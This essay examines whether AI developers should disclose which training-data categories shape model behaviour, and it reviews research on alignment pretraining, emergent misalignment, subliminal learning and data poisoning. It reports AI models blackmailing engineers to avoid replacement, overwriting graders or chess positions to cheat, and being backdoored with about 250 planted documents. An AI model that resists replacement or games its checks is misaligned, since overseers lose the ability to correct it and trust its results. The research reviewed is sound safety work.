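# Should AI developers disclose what in their training data shapes model behaviour?

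## What would developers have to disclose, and to whom?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from trillions of words of web pages, books, computer code and other text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Developers seldom disclose what text they used. Laws in California and the European Union now require a summary, mostly about where the data came from and who holds rights in it. To disclose what shapes behaviour, a developer would report how much of its data belongs to kinds of text that plausibly change how the model acts, such as stories in which an AI turns on its makers.

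### From raw text to a finished model

A model's *training corpus* is all the data used to train it, across every stage. Developers measure it in *tokens*, each roughly a word or part of a word. Assembling a corpus mostly means discarding text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English, and pages that were too short, too long or full of symbols, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of others. After the team removed these, along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate, 9.7 billion documents remained, about 4% of the starting number.

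The team then decided how much of each kind of text to use. It automatically sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. It trained many very small models on different mixtures of sources and used their test scores to predict which mixture would work best for the full-size model. Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same documents several times, up to seven for Olmo 3. In one example, the team discards the worst 40% of the text and uses the best 5% seven times.

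Developers are still working out how often to repeat training data. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Laguna developers found that a mixture they had designed by hand repeated the most valued sources too much, and replaced it with an automated procedure. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports experiments that mixed one scarce source with plentiful general text, in which the best number of repetitions rose steadily with the length of the training run.

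In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model is given the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, and the training procedure corrects it, trillions of times over. *The persona selection model*, an explainer by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. *Post-training* then turns this predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Olmo 3's post-training used example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

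Many developers add a shorter stage, *midtraining*, between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion for pretraining, and more than half of it was *synthetic data*, meaning text that another model wrote or rewrote. For example, the team used a commercial model to turn Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. The proportions of data can also change within a stage. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models trained on as many as six successive mixtures, with web text at 70–80% in the early ones and less in the later ones.

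### Dispositions, and the text that may shape them

A *disposition*, also called a "propensity", is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as to deceive or flatter. It differs from an ability, since a model may be able to forge an invoice but hardly ever do so. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked their models 4,174 questions about high-stakes situations and counted how often each model chose the worse of two actions. The counts changed when the researchers added synthetic text about AI amounting to about 1% of the training data.

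A *behaviour-relevant category* is a kind of training text that plausibly changes a model's dispositions. This bar is deliberately low, so that text can qualify before anyone has shown what it does.

Fiction about AI is the best-known candidate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer essay behind Anthropic's explainer, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, if the AI characters in the pretraining text mostly resemble HAL 9000 or the Terminator, the Assistant may take on some of their traits. Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is the whole explanation or that it will still hold under longer and more intensive post-training.

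*Manipulation manuals* teach readers to pressure, seduce or deceive other people. The concern is that a model trained on them will tend to manipulate people, as well as know how to. *Extremist texts*, such as manifestos and recruitment material, might lead a model to express their views, perhaps only when a user's question resembles the source text.

All of these labels are imprecise. Tice and colleagues filtered AI-related text out of their pretraining data with a blocklist that caught general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human characters, and it flagged 9.30% of the data. Short stories about robots would make up far less. Any figure for "text about AI" therefore means little unless the developer states what it counted.

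### Origin, legal status, composition and decisions

Developers can report four different kinds of information about their data. *Origin* covers where the text came from, and when and how the developer obtained it. *Legal status* covers copyright, licences, personal information and whether the text's owner had objected to its use. *Composition* is the proportion of each kind of text, such as fiction or medical advice. *Decisions* are what the developer chose to keep, remove, rewrite or repeat, and why.

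A developer can fully disclose the origin and legal status of its training data without disclosing what the data is about. Take an invented web forum called Harbour Board. The developer reports that its own crawler copied the forum in March 2025, collected 40 million posts, or 2 billion tokens, and that it deleted email addresses. It also reports that members keep the copyright in their posts, the terms of use permit copying, and the site carried no opt-out signal. A member can learn from this entry whether her posts went into a model. But the entry would be the same whether members discussed boat engines, wrote serial stories about ships' computers that murder the crew, shared scripts for talking pensioners out of their savings, or recruited for a militia.

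Even a topic label would tell readers less than it seems to about what a model was trained on, because developers filter and repeat text after crawling it. Suppose a forum is mostly about engines but includes some fiction, and the developer's quality filter favours long, fluent posts. If the filter drops three quarters of the threads and the developer trains on the top-scoring ones five times, the forum could contribute mostly fiction.

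Real disclosure forms produce entries much like the one for Harbour Board. The European template has developers list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, by volume, and the opt-out signals they honoured, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does treat composition as a separate item. It scores companies on what they disclose about how they acquired their data, how they processed it and what properties it has, including the mix of subject areas. Companies scored lowest on data properties, with an average of 15%.

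The different kinds of information also serve different readers. In *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for an index of open models, Blankvoort (2026) says that a list of sources is useful to people assessing rights, the exact mixture to those doing theoretical evaluation, the filtering method to people who want to replicate the work, and the full dataset to open-source developers. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) focuses on developers' decisions, arguing that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why a developer put it there or how anyone could contest the choice. For instance, outsiders do not know how the big companies' crawlers rank the pages they might collect.

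### A mock entry

A report on behaviour-relevant categories would consist mainly of composition, with a few decisions attached. It needs two measures of quantity. *Raw share* is the fraction of a corpus's distinct tokens that belongs to a category, with each text counted once. *Effective share* is the fraction of the tokens seen in training that belongs to it, counting repetition. One follows from the other:

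effective share = raw share × (average passes over the category ÷ average passes over the whole corpus)

For Olmo 3, web pages from a mathematics collection called FineMath made up about 0.37% of the pool of text the team drew from, but 2.56% of the tokens in the pretraining mixture. The team trained the model on the collection more than four times on average, while leaving much of the ordinary web text unused. The 0.37% figure only approximates the collection's raw share, because the pool includes text that never reached the model. The two shares would be the same if a developer used every text the same number of times.

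The entries below are an illustration, and the model, the category definitions and all the numbers are invented. The imaginary corpus has 10 trillion distinct tokens. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 100 billion of them in midtraining.

| Category | Definition | Raw share | Effective share | Training stage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction about AI | Stories, novels and scripts with an artificial mind as a character | 0.2% | 0.4% | Pretraining | Repeated: three passes on average |
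| Fiction about AI | As above; synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs | 0.01% | 0.007% | Midtraining | Kept: one pass |
| Manipulation manuals | Texts that instruct a reader in deceiving or pressuring people | 0.01% | 0.007% | Pretraining | Kept: one pass |
| Extremist texts | Texts that advocate violence for a political or religious cause | 0.005% | 0.003% | Pretraining | Filtered: nine tenths removed, the rest one pass |

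In the top row, the developer trained on 20 billion distinct tokens of fiction three times, which makes 60 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens. It trained on the average text in this corpus one and a half times, so fiction's effective share is double its raw share. The developer did not repeat the manuals, so their effective share is lower than their raw share because it repeated other texts.

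The table has a column for the training stage because of rows like the second. The synthetic stories and the manuals have the same share of the whole, a billion tokens each, but the manuals are scattered through the long first stage, while the stories make up 1% of everything the model saw in midtraining. This difference matters because, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models that saw different synthetic documents in midtraining can adopt different values even after identical alignment training. The treatment column shows whether a category was always rare or the developer cut it down.

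### Recipients and purposes

Such a report could go to the public. Two laws already make other information about training data public. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which are fit for many different tasks, to publish a description of their training content, known as the *public summary*. Since 1 January 2026, California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

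A developer could also disclose this information to a *regulator* in confidence. In Europe, that would be the *AI Office*, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Or the developer could open its records to an *auditor*, an independent party with access to check the developer's statements. This access can be extensive. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model released with its complete pretraining data and with software that lets any outsider recompute a single training step and compare the result with the published record, so that many auditors together could cover the run. People without access have weaker tools, chiefly *membership inference*, which means testing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. A developer could combine these channels, for example by publishing rounded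 shares, sending the regulator exact ones with the definitions behind them, and letting an auditor draw samples from the corpus.

Most ambitiously, recipients could use the report to predict from the shares, before release, how a model is likely to act. This requires knowing how quantities of text relate to dispositions. Using the report to direct tests requires less. An evaluator who learns that a model was trained five times on manipulation manuals has reason to test it harder for manipulation, whether or not the manuals turn out to have had any effect.

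*Explaining incidents* means finding out why something went wrong. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. On their account, when the model met an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Anthropic put this more bluntly in a public statement, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The researchers' evidence was indirect. A related model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct.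 A category report showing how much science fiction about AI was in the training data would have given outsiders one more fact for checking the explanation.

The remaining purpose is *changing what developers do*. After their diagnosis, Anthropic's researchers tried to fix the problem by changing the training data. In one experiment, synthetic documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with fictional stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers did this without any duty to report. A duty would be aimed at companies that have never measured how much such text they train on. The theory is that someone who has to produce the figure will look at it before choosing the next training mixture, or that customers and critics will compare it with a competitor's.

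## Does the make-up of the training data change how a model behaves?

Reporting how much of a corpus belongs to a category is useful only if text of that kind affects the model's behaviour. The cleanest way to find out is to train the same model from scratch several times, varying only one kind of text, but this takes a lot of compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes varying the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, but only in an artificial miniature world, on the grounds that doing the same in ordinary language would be "computationally prohibitive" at a meaningful scale. Most researchers have worked with small models or given an existing model some extra training.

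In this literature, a model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it tends not to, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues came closest to the clean test by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One was trained on unfiltered web text, with its usual amount of writing about AI. For another, the team removed everything their blocklist flagged and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, or 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. For one of these models, the synthetic documents described AIs that misbehaved, and for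 the other they described AIs that behaved well, often after considering the worse course and rejecting it.

The team built the test before the documents. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, then write the 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. In every question, the worse action offers something that would help an AI with almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

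Other language models then wrote the synthetic documents based on 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents per question on each side. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plots. The team left out the 1,503 questions that came from a textbook, to test whether an effect spread to situations the documents had not covered. Each score below is the share of answers in which the model chose the worse option, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question, because small models often pick an option just for its position.

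| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, and it carried over almost fully to the textbook questions. The documents about misbehaving AIs raised the score from 45% to 51% on the questions they were written around and did not raise it on the others. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. These figures are much better evidence that good examples teach a small model to choose well than that bad examples teach it to choose badly.

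The result depends on when in training the misbehaving-AI documents appear. In further runs, the team held them back until midtraining, and the score rose to 67%. It rose to 73.5% when the team held them back until a final stage of extra training on one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both scores are well above chance, and the models reached them with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

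All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs kept most of its lead. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the worse action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of documents about misbehaving AIs depended on when they appeared in training. The model trained on them throughout behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. The team tentatively suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to identify and suppress. But when the same kind of documents came only at the end of pretraining, the harm lasted, with scores of about 45% after post-training against 35% for the unfiltered model.

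These results have changed between versions of the paper. In a December 2025 draft, which used less synthetic text and added it only in midtraining, Tice and colleagues reported that scores rose from 41% to 61% with text about misbehaving AIs and fell to 4% with text about well-behaved ones. They also reported that harmless later training, on quizzes and Python problems, moved models back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. That finding disappeared when they repeated the test with far more data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The main results may be more reliable, but the team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

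The change in disposition was also fairly narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests for traits such as narcissism. The documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect the models against *emergent misalignment*, in which later training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general.

### Natural text, and fiction in particular

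Only the comparison with the filtered model measures the effect of text that people wrote. Filtering out text about AI cut the bad choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to push a small model towards the worse option. After post-training, the gap on the article questions shrank to four points, or about ten when the team told the model it was an AI assistant. But because the blocklist was so broad, the experiment cannot show whether writing about hostile machines or general discussion of AI was responsible.

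The team tested fiction separately, but only the benign kind. In one run they added 880 million tokens of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. In another they used 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. Both did far worse than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Most of the words in a story go to plot, scenery and other characters, and a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a novel to a dispute over its own shutdown. The targeted documents also resembled the test.

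Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 of them, some 30 million tokens, to documents about the principles Claude should follow. Compared with the documents alone, adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few of the stories related to blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They explained the AI character's reasons and state of mind, which the rewritten novels may not have done. The researchers are not sure whether these explanations led to the improvement or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

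Both teams added good fiction, but neither measured the effect of removing the existing science fiction from a corpus while keeping the rest of the writing about AI. We would learn the most about the best-known category of behaviour-relevant data from that experiment.

### Larger models

A model of 6.9 billion parameters is far behind current commercial systems, and its post-training in this experiment left out the reinforcement learning that laboratories now rely on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through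 reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than the small models' had been, and all three chose well much more often. The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. On five, reading about good AIs rather than bad ones made little difference. On a sixth, which tests for concern about human well-being in difficult trade-offs, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better. The model trained on good examples did clearly better only on the seventh, a blackmail scenario. In tests where the models carried out tasks, some of which were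 impossible without cheating, the three had similar average scores.

On every chat test, models trained on either set of documents were also at least as well aligned as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient to the model. If so, the amount of text about AI alignment could matter more than whether the AIs in it behave well or badly. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few or come too late in training.

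Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model and found that those first trained on documents about Claude's principles stayed ahead throughout. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Anthropic's documents were about Claude by name and explained why it should act as it does, while OpenAI's described assorted fictional AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers some outside support for using documents to teach values. It reports that they worked especially well compared with instruction-style examples, though it lacked the computing power for a full comparison.

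It is still unclear whether effects like these grow or fade with scale. The most direct measurement comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In these comments, which made up only 0.55% of the tokens, the future assistant weighs what it has just read against a written set of principles. Models made better choices in moral dilemmas after post-training if they saw the comments from the start of pretraining, but not if they saw them only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

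This striking trend rests on only two small models, which differ in both size and amount of data. The benefit also shrank when post-training did not match the character the comments had built up. Adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early for resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful answer.

### Documents about cheating

Anthropic had tried a related experiment on *reward hacking* in January 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, such as writing code that fools the tests instead of solving the problem. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of synthetic documents, one in which Claude hacks whenever it can and one in which it never does. The documents discuss the behaviour without giving examples,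 so a model that cheated more afterwards would have learned to do so from description alone. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, with three passes over each. The hacking set contained 150 million tokens and the other set 92 million.

The researchers then gave the models tasks with a mild temptation, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. In the largest model, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a small Claude model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. But one mid-sized model did not hack more often after reading that Claude always hacks, and the researchers do not know why.

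The more alarming behaviour was much rarer. After light training in how to format answers, the Haiku model that had read the hacking documents tried to overwrite the program grading its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version. Realistic post-training reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero. Some milder effects remained, including slightly more hacking on the tempting tasks and, under some kinds of post-training, more flattery of users' political views. Hu and colleagues tested supervised training and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that using both in sequence, as in a commercial model, would remove more of these effects.

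One follow-up suggests that post-training can hide an effect without erasing it. The researchers took models that seemed clean after supervised training and put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack, but those that had been trained on the hacking documents reasoned about maximising their reward much more often. The exposure was unnaturally strong, with many documents on one subject concentrated at the end of pretraining, and the researchers say the results are no immediate cause for concern about current models.

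### Laboratories' accounts of their own models

Anthropic is the only developer in this debate that has blamed web text for a specific failure in its own product. Its public statement called such text "the original source of the behavior", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. OpenAI treats this idea as a hypothesis. Its researchers write that stories of humans losing control to malicious AIs could shape what agents expect of themselves, but the results they report, described above, are mostly negative.

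Anthropic's research gives more weight to gaps in safety training, which Kutasov and colleagues trace to a heavy reliance on chat examples without tool use. Their most efficient remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of chats in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell from 22% to about 1%. On these tests, a small amount of the right post-training was enough to override whatever the model had learned in pretraining.

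This fits an argument that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made before the Tice experiment. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes pretraining as a minority influence on a model's alignment. The evidence it gives is that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. That seems right for ordinary conversation, but Anthropic's claim is about situations that safety training did not cover, where the model has to rely on something else.

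OpenAI's experiment is also some evidence against the fallback theory. Its models had no safety training, so under that theory they should have relied heavily on what they had read about AIs. But on most tests, it made no consistent difference which documents they had read. The exception was the blackmail scenario, and blackmail is also the behaviour that Anthropic was trying to explain. Taking the two together, I think stories about AI can matter in scenes that closely resemble them, but the case for a wider influence on large models is weak so far.

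### Toxic, extremist and manipulative text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models can produce abuse even without a provocative prompt, and linked this to toxic web text in their training data. Further pretraining reduced the unprompted abuse, but some prompts could still produce it. The obvious response was to filter out toxic text, as many developers do.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) complicates that lesson. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained each mixture twice. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. Before post-training, the score on one standard set of prompts rose as expected, from 41 with no 4chan data to 50 with 10%. After training on pairs of better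 and worse answers, the order reversed, and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27 while the model with none scored 39. Supervised training on example conversations produced a much smaller difference in the same direction, 38 against 39.

Their explanation is that a model which has seen little abuse represents it poorly, mixed with unrelated ideas, so post-training cannot suppress it without disturbing other things. With more examples, the concept becomes distinct enough to target. In support of this, simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model that had seen 4chan. The benefit has a limit, since the scores began to rise again beyond 10–15%. Tice and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for their misbehaving-AI documents, where early exposure also seemed to help post-training.

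The 4chan posts are the closest text in these experiments to extremist writing, because they come from the forum's "politically incorrect" board. But a toxicity score measures abusive language, so a politely worded extremist manifesto could score very low. The score does not measure whether a model will argue for political violence or help to recruit someone.

There is even less evidence about manipulation manuals. None of these experiments trained a model on manuals of persuasion, seduction or fraud. Some measured deception and flattery, but they varied text about how AIs behave, not text about how to manipulate people. A model trained on such manuals could plausibly become more manipulative, but given the 4chan result, it is about as plausible that it would become better at recognising manipulation and easier to train not to manipulate.

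### What filtering changes

Developers may filter out a category of text to limit what a model knows or to change how it tends to act. The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to limit knowledge. A model that never learned a dangerous technique cannot explain it, however it tends to act. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) as showing that rigorous filtering of pretraining data can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical topic.

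Studies conflict on whether filtering training data improves a model's disposition. Filtering out text about AI helped Tice and colleagues' small models, but part of the effect was on their knowledge. The filtered model answered personality questions closer to random and scored worse for traits such as psychopathy, which the team attributes to a poor grasp of how an AI system is supposed to behave. Minder and colleagues tested a model that learned nothing from documents a classifier had rated harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. It did worse than the models trained with the assistant's comments, which also learned from the harmful documents. In an early online account of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the team wrote that filtering "consistently makes models less safe".

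Filtering post-training data has also had disappointing results. Anthropic's researchers generated thousands of scenarios much like their misconduct tests, kept only the transcripts in which Claude behaved well, and trained on those. Misconduct only fell from 22% to 15%. When they also had the model write out its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly reports that AI-generated training examples still produced misalignment after the harmful actions were removed.

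*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It describes using an AI to read a dataset and predict which failures training on it will cause, then removing the examples that look most harmful. The forecasts were well above chance, though leading models did poorly when simply asked to make them. On real post-training data, removing these examples usually improved answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether this helped in open conversation.

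If a developer disclosed that it had removed nine tenths of the extremist texts from its training data, that would be fair evidence that the model contains less information about them, but little evidence of how the model behaves.

### The evidence by category

The percentages in the rows for Tice and colleagues are the share of article questions on which the model chose the worse action. "Before" and "after" mean before and after post-training.

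| Category | Best evidence | Size of effect before | Model size | Does it survive post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text about well-behaved AI | Tice and colleagues | 45% to 9% | 6.9 billion parameters | Yes: 13%, against 35% without it |
| Synthetic text about misbehaving AI | Tice and colleagues | 45% to 51% if spread throughout; to 73.5% if added at the end | 6.9 billion | Reversed if spread throughout (27% against 35%); yes if added at the end (46% against 35%) |
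| Both of the above, in a larger model | OpenAI | Main tests came after post-training | Similar to o4-mini; parameters undisclosed | Small effect on similar questions; no consistent effect on chat or agent tests |
| All natural text about AI | Tice and colleagues, by filtering it out | 45% to 31% | 6.9 billion | Partly: 31% against 35% |
| Fiction about well-behaved AI | Kutasov and colleagues | Blackmail from 65% to 19%, combined with documents about Claude's principles | Claude models; parameters undisclosed | Documents about principles: yes. Stories alone: not separately reported |
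| Existing fiction about hostile AI | Indirect only | Not isolated | – | Unknown |
| Documents about reward hacking | Hu and colleagues | Hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% | Undisclosed | Mostly not; slight traces remain |
| Toxic text | Li and colleagues | Toxicity score from 41 to 50 with 10% 4chan | 1 billion | Reversed: 27, against 39 without it |
| Extremist texts | 4chan posts, as a rough stand-in | Measured for abusive language only | 1 billion | Unknown for extremist views |
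| Manipulation manuals | None of these experiments | Not measured | – | Unknown |

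## When would a category report mislead?

A reader could misjudge a model even if its developer honestly measured and published each category's share of the training data. The text that changed the model may carry a harmless label or be too scarce to show up in the report, or later training may have reversed its effect. Researchers have produced examples of all three since 2025, and some weaken the case for category reports more than others.

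### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, meaning that they gave the finished model a short extra round of training. They used 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier, and how often it happened depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had chosen as interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

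In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result without code, using wrong answers to questions about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. A report that sorted this data by subject would list 6,000 questions about car maintenance whether the answers were right or wrong.

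A more specific label, such as "insecure code", would not be enough either. Betley and colleagues built a control dataset with the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on it behaved normally on the standard questions. The code was identical, so the difference must lie in what the exchange implied about the assistant. OpenAI's researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In that case the harmful influence was the scoring rule, which a report on the composition of text would not cover.

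The effect is less regular than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code. Only two models became reliably more misaligned when trained on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. So the same data can be harmless or harmful depending on how long a developer trains on it. Other kinds of data can also misalign smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly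 harmful medical, legal and security answers, and 17–35% of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned.

OpenAI's explanation resembles the persona selection model described earlier. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on it strengthens that character and its other behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival accounts, one based on the intent that the data implies and the other on the training process itself. It calls the question open because each account rests on experiments with different data and models.

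Emergent misalignment means that a category report can't assume the subject of a text shows how it will affect a model. It is less of a problem for reporting percentages. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of 6,000, misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. A report could capture this if it covered post-training separately and had a category for answers that mislead or endanger the user. In percentages for the whole corpus, a few thousand examples would be too small a share to notice.

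### Traits with no visible trace

Even a careful reader of the training data would find nothing to report in cases of *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to name owls as its favourite animal.

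The original result required the teacher and student to derive from the same base model. In theory, if two models start from the same parameters, a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which store the teacher's preferences too. This argument doesn't apply to unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

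The condition now looks like a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how often a student developed a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of under one point, although one student gained 61 points. Preferences also transferred between the Pythia and OLMo families, but usually weakly.

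An owl preference is harmless, but more worrying traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. They then trained students from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training. Besides the numbers, the researchers gave the students the probabilities the teacher had assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens. Developers often use such probabilities when they train a small model to imitate a large one.

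Subliminal learning may not be robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, and in 13% when the researchers left the instruction out. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the parameters, but in a model with only 160 million of them. These results leave it unclear how much subliminal learning matters in a commercial training run.

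A classifier that sorts text by content would label the number lists "numbers", whatever the teacher model was like. Developers could help by stating which model wrote the synthetic data and whether it shares a base model with the new one. Existing disclosure forms already concentrate on the data's origin, which matters more as developers use more synthetic data.

### Very small quantities

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied *poisoning*, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They found that about 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text was 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

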